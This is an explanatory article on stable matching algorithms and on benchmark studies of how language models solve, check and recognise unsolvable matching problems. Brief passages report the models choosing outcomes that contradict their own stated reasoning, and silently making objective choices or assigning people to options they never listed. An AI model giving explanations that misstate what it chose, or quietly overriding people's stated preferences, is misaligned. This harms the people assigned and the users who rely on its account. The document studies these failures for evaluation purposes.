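Matching Ana with the printer, Ben with the garage and Cara with the bakery would not be stable. Ana prefers the bakery to the printer, and the bakery prefers Ana to Cara, so Ana and the bakery form a blocking pair.

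In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure, deferred acceptance, that always finds a stable matching when everyone has a complete ranking without ties. People on one side propose, starting with their favourite and moving down their list when someone turns them down. Those on the other side provisionally keep the best proposal so far. If the trainees propose, it goes like this:

1. Cara proposes to the bakery, which provisionally accepts her.
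2. Ana proposes to the bakery. It prefers Ana, so it accepts her and drops Cara.
3. Ben proposes to the garage, which accepts him.
4. Cara proposes to the printer, the next on her list, which accepts her.

The matching is stable because it has no blocking pairs. Ana and Ben have their first choices, so neither would leave. Cara would rather be at the bakery, but the bakery prefers Ana. Cara wouldn't move to the garage either, because she ranks it below the printer.

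The procedure works because employers drop a trainee only for one they rank higher. If a trainee prefers another employer to the one she ends up with, she must already have proposed to it and been turned down for someone it ranks higher.

If the employers propose instead, Ben goes to the bakery and Ana to the garage, while Cara still goes to the printer. This matching is also stable, but the bakery and the garage get their first choices while Ana and Ben get their second. In general, the proposing side gets its best stable matching and the other side gets its worst. A request for "a stable matching" therefore doesn't specify which side to favour.

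### When ties rule out a solution

With ties, there are three kinds of stability, which differ in what it takes for a pair to block.

| Kind of stability | Two people block the matching if, by pairing up, |
|---|---|
| Weak | both would be better off |
| Strong | neither would be worse off and at least one would be better off |
| Super | neither would be worse off |

A weakly stable matching always exists, because you can break ties in any way and run deferred acceptance. A strongly stable or super-stable matching may not exist. If two trainees and two employers are all indifferent, there are only two possible matchings. In both, each trainee could switch to the other employer without making anyone in the new pair worse off, so neither matching is super-stable. Both are strongly stable, because nobody would gain by switching.

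Now suppose that both employers prefer Ana to Ben, while Ana is still indifferent. Whichever employer gets Ben would gain by hiring Ana, and she would lose nothing by moving, so no strongly stable matching exists either.

Super stability helps when a tie might hide a real preference, because a super-stable matching remains stable however you break the ties. If breaking them could make two people prefer each other to their partners, each must already have found the other at least as good as their partner. That pair would have blocked the matching, so it would not have been super-stable.

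The core applies the same idea to groups. In a housing market, everyone starts with a home and can swap. An allocation is in the weak core if no group could trade its original homes among themselves and leave every member better off. It is in the strict core if no group could trade so that at least one member gains and none loses. The weak core always contains an allocation, but the strict core can be empty. Suppose two people both want the same neighbour's flat most, and she would be equally happy to swap for either of theirs. If she trades with one, the other can offer her a swap that makes them better off and leaves her no worse off, so no trade she makes is in the strict core.

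### How models do when a stable matching exists

Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, tested seven models on 300 preference profiles, with 10, 20 or 50 people on each side. Rankings were random in half of the profiles. In the other half, everyone on one side ranked the other side in the same order, called a master list. A market with a master list has only one stable matching, which is easy to find by going down the list and giving each person their favourite among the partners still available.

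The benchmark has 2,850 questions. Models had to produce a stable matching, repair an unstable one, say whether a given matching was stable, or answer simple questions about the rankings. The table shows how often four of the models produced a stable matching, and each figure is based on 50 markets.

| People per side | Rankings | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
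| 10 | Random | 98% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| 10 | Master list | 98% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 20 | Random | 90% | 42% | 68% | 14% |
| 20 | Master list | 88% | 86% | 80% | 34% |
| 50 | Random | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | Master list | 40% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no special training in reasoning, solved at most 8 per cent of even the smallest markets.

All the models mentioned deferred acceptance without being told about it, and giving them the steps rarely made a significant difference, so their failures did not come from lacking the method. Their wrong answers were also much closer to stable than random matchings were. When Gemini 2.5 Pro returned a complete but unstable matching, an average of 7 per cent of people were in a blocking pair, compared with 77 to 95 per cent in random matchings, depending on market size.

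Repairing a matching was no easier than producing one. In one version of the task, the matching to be repaired had a single blocking pair, so in the largest markets only two of the 100 people had a reason to leave their match. After Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to repair it, about 21 people had a reason to leave.

Detecting instability was easier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 92 per cent of those questions right. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 57 and 58 per cent, about what a model would have scored by always answering "unstable", since the design implies that 600 of the 1,050 matchings were unstable. Both models leaned heavily towards that answer and often reported blocking pairs that did not exist. The reasoning models tended instead to call unstable matchings stable. They easily recognised instability when a matching had many blocking pairs but were less reliable when it had only one, which is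 when a check is most useful.

Models showed similar weaknesses on a second benchmark, which used smaller markets. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models on 369 college-admission problems with 5 to 20 students, in which a college could take several students up to a limit. The two reasoning models, QwQ and GPT-oss, did far better than the others. No prompt was consistently best, not even one that included a working Python program for deferred acceptance.

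### How small errors add up

The best models in the 2025 study by Hosseini and colleagues made few mistakes on single steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99.7 per cent of the simple questions right, including ones about whether someone with a partner would accept a new proposal. But a large market needs a lot of steps. With random rankings, deferred acceptance ends once everyone on the receiving side has had a proposal, which is like collecting a full set of stickers from random packets. With $n$ people on each side, the average number of proposals is at most

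$$n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right),$$

or about 29, 72 and 225 for the three sizes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and that its errors are independent. It would complete all 225 steps correctly only about 10 per cent of the time ($0.99^{225} \approx 0.10$).

That is close to the 8 per cent that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved, but compounding alone can't explain the results. The same error rate would give 48 per cent with 20 people on each side, where Gemini achieved 90. Its results imply an error rate per step of about 0.15 per cent with 20 people and 1.1 per cent with 50, more than seven times as high. Each step is probably harder in a large market because the model has to find its place in longer lists. Some models also failed to return a valid matching in the largest markets.

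Real preferences can make the task even longer, because people who agree on who is desirable compete for the same partners. Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, simulated a Chinese marriage market with 50 men and 50 women. Deferred acceptance took an average of 873 proposals and left no blocking pairs. A language model that received all the rankings left an average of 9.4 blocking pairs, though the number varied widely between markets. The paper appeared in September 2026, so the weakness found in the 2025 benchmarks also appears in later work.

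Training has helped in smaller markets but not in large ones. In the 2025 study, Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 10,000 worked examples of deferred acceptance. QwQ-32B's score rose from 83 to 100 per cent in markets with 10 people per side and from 24 to 100 per cent with 20. With 50, all three models still scored zero. The researchers conclude that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem of large inputs. However, they limited each training example to 10,000 tokens, and the rankings alone in a market with 50 people per side contain 5,000 names. The limit probably cut off the largest examples, so the models may never have seen one in full.

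### Recognising that no solution exists

Every market described so far had a stable matching. The August 2026 study by Hosseini and colleagues also tested three conditions that can be impossible to meet: the strict core, strong stability and super stability. For each condition, the researchers gave the same four models 30 markets with a solution and 30 without, and told the models that they could return an empty answer if no solution existed.

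The table gives the results for super stability.

| Model | People per side | Found a solution when there was one | Gave no valid matching when there was one | Correctly answered that there was none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 87% | 3% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 23% | 60% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 3% | 80% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0% | 13% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0% | 93% | 97% |
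| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 0% | 43% | 53% |

With 10 people per side, GPT-5.2 could tell markets that had a stable matching from those that didn't. It nearly always found a stable matching if there was one, and most of its failures on the impossible markets were attempts that ran out of time. With 30 per side, it largely stopped distinguishing between the two. Its score on impossible markets rose to 97 per cent, but it also failed to give a matching in 93 per cent of the markets that had one.

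The paper gives two explanations for the high scores. One appendix attributes them to a bias towards the empty answer. Another attributes them to an ability that improves with size, and notes that all of GPT-5.2's arguments that no super-stable matching existed were correct. But those arguments all came from markets without a solution, where that conclusion couldn't be wrong. The results for the solvable markets fit the bias explanation much better.

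Giving models the option of an empty answer when no solution exists had mixed effects. It lowered Gemini's success at finding strongly stable matchings from 90 to 70 per cent in the small markets, but raised GPT-5.2's success at finding a strict-core allocation from 77 to 100 per cent. Without the option, in 180 attempts at impossible problems, GPT-5.2 never said that no solution existed. On impossible super-stability problems, also without the option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned a matching, which had to be wrong, while gpt-oss-120b gave no valid matching 87 per cent of the time with 10 people per side and every time with 30.

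For the strict core, the models hardly ever gave the empty answer but failed in a different way. GPT-5.2 solved all the small solvable markets by choosing how to break each tie so that more people could trade. With 30 people, it broke every tie in the order listed in half of its answers, and none of those answers was in the strict core. These markets are harder than typical ones because Hosseini and colleagues selected them so that an outcome meeting one condition would not also meet another by luck. Breaking ties in the order listed might work more often in a market with few ties.

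### Choosing from a menu

Checking a finished matching should be easier than producing one, so the researchers also gave the models a list of outcomes and asked which one met the condition. In some versions, the list included "none of the above".

When choosing from a menu of outcomes, the models made the opposite mistake and accepted invalid ones. No model chose "none of the above" when the menu included a correct outcome. When no outcome was correct, GPT-5.2, Gemini and gpt-oss chose "none of the above" only 56 to 61 per cent of the time, and Claude 3 per cent. Nearly all the wrong choices met a weaker condition than the one required, such as weak rather than strong stability. A model that returns too many empty answers when building a matching may therefore still accept an invalid matching proposed by someone else.

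The researchers also asked the models which outcome they preferred, without naming a condition, and compared their choices with the reasons they gave. Another model judged from each explanation which condition the choice was meant to meet, and its judgements agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 36 responses. The models often chose an outcome that didn't meet the condition they appeared to be aiming for, especially when there were ties or missing preferences. For example, a model might argue for one kind of stability and then choose a matching with another. An explanation that mentions the right condition is therefore no evidence that the outcome meets it.

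### Feedback and code

Two kinds of help improved the results, but neither was reliable. In the first, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 got up to three attempts at each problem, and after each wrong answer a program listed the groups or pairs that blocked it. This helped a lot with the strict core but very little with super stability. Hosseini and colleagues explain that the models usually returned an empty answer for super stability, which gave the program no blocking pairs to list. That is only part of the explanation. The models then learned from the feedback that a solution existed and still couldn't find it, so wrongly answering that none existed wasn't their only problem. Fauchard and colleagues gave up to five rounds of feedback and found that more attempts could even do harm, with performance peaking early and then declining significantly.

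The second kind of help was to let models write and run programs. GPT-5.2 did best, although each figure comes from only ten markets.

| People per side | Strict core: solution exists | Strict core: none exists | Super stability: solution exists | Super stability: none exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 100% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

With ten people per side, the program could fall back on trying all 3.6 million possible matchings. With 30, there are about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$, so GPT-5.2 switched to more selective searches. For the strict core, it usually broke ties at random until it found an allocation that passed a check. This method can never show that no solution exists, and at 50 people it ran out of time on most of the markets that had none.

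For super stability with 50 people, GPT-5.2 tried to write a known fast algorithm but left out the step where someone with several equally good proposals has to release them all. Most attempts ran past the 20-minute limit, and those that finished on solvable markets wrongly reported that no solution existed. Gemini's programs were worse because they usually applied a textbook method without checking the result.

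### Why not just use a standard solver?

Given these results, anyone computing an official match should use an ordinary program rather than ask a language model to work through hundreds of proposals. A program can run deferred acceptance for 50 people per side in a fraction of a second, and there are also fast published algorithms for strong stability, super stability and the strict core. Using a program avoids the errors that build up when a language model works through many steps, and the right algorithm can also establish that no solution exists.

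It also suits what the models are good at. They named the right algorithm unprompted, so they may well be able to choose which program to call. The program should already be tested, though, because a model that writes a new one each time could write a faulty one, as GPT-5.2 did.

Someone has to choose which condition the solver uses. In the simulated marriage market, Fan and colleagues also tried a decentralised process in which people met a few candidates at a time and learned who was likely to accept them. It scored slightly higher than deferred acceptance on the couples' combined satisfaction (56.0 compared with 54.9), but left some blocking pairs. Stability may be worth the lower satisfaction if people can easily leave their partners, but a designer might prefer the higher satisfaction if the assignment is binding. Someone also has to decide which side proposes and how to handle ties.

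A model may make these decisions without mentioning them. In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, the objective depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked for an allocation without giving an objective, the models defaulted to the best-known algorithm for that kind of problem. When they offered several allocations and asked which was best, the models usually picked the one with the lowest total of everyone's ranks. The models also tended to give people options they hadn't listed when there weren't enough listed ones for everyone. This would be bad for a student who left a college off her list because she would rather not go there.

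A solver's result also depends on the rankings it receives, which may come from a proxy. Suppose the bakery really prefers Cara to Ana, but its proxy submits the ranking in the table. The solver sends Ana to the bakery, Ben to the garage and Cara to the printer, as before. With the true ranking, deferred acceptance would have sent Ben to the bakery and Ana to the garage. Cara, whom the proxy ranked too low, would still have gone to the printer, so the one reversed comparison changed only the other two trainees' places. A check against the submitted rankings finds nothing wrong, but Cara and the bakery are a blocking pair under their real preferences.

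Participants, whether people or models, must also be willing to submit honest rankings. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the proposing side, meaning nobody on that side can gain by lying, but the other side sometimes can. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* compared several mechanisms with free negotiation between language models and found that designed mechanisms were still needed to prevent market failure. Results came closest to the designer's intention when the mechanism was strategy-proof. Some mechanism descriptions may have been too complicated for the models to follow, so a model that misunderstood the rules could still give a correct solver poor inputs.

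### How to check an outcome by program

Checking a matching takes far less work than finding one, and it's worth doing even if the matching came from a trusted solver. With 50 people on each side, there are only 2,500 pairs to examine.

1. Confirm that nobody appears twice, that nobody is missing unless the rules allow it, and that nobody has a partner they left off their list.
2. Go through every pair who aren't partners and ask whether each would be better off, worse off or equally well off with the other.
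3. Apply the definition in the table of stability conditions, and record every pair that blocks.
4. If the answer is that no solution exists, run an exact algorithm for that condition. There's no matching to check, so the first three steps can't confirm it.
5. Reverse any comparison that the proxy wasn't sure about and solve the problem again. If the outcome changes, ask the person.

The check itself can be wrong if it uses the wrong definition of a blocking pair. In one passage, the 2025 paper by Hosseini and colleagues describes a blocking pair as one in which either person prefers the other, although its formal definition and pseudocode correctly require both. A program based on that passage would reject the stable matching in the example, because Cara prefers the bakery even though the bakery doesn't prefer her.

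Researchers can catch such mistakes by comparing the program with exhaustive search in markets small enough to list every matching. With five people per side, there are only 120 complete matchings. For the 2026 study, Hosseini and colleagues made this comparison on 1,800 random problems with up to five people per side, and their checking programs agreed with the exhaustive search every time. The test problems should include plenty of ties and some markets without a solution, since a program that handles strict rankings perfectly may still confuse weak stability with strong stability.
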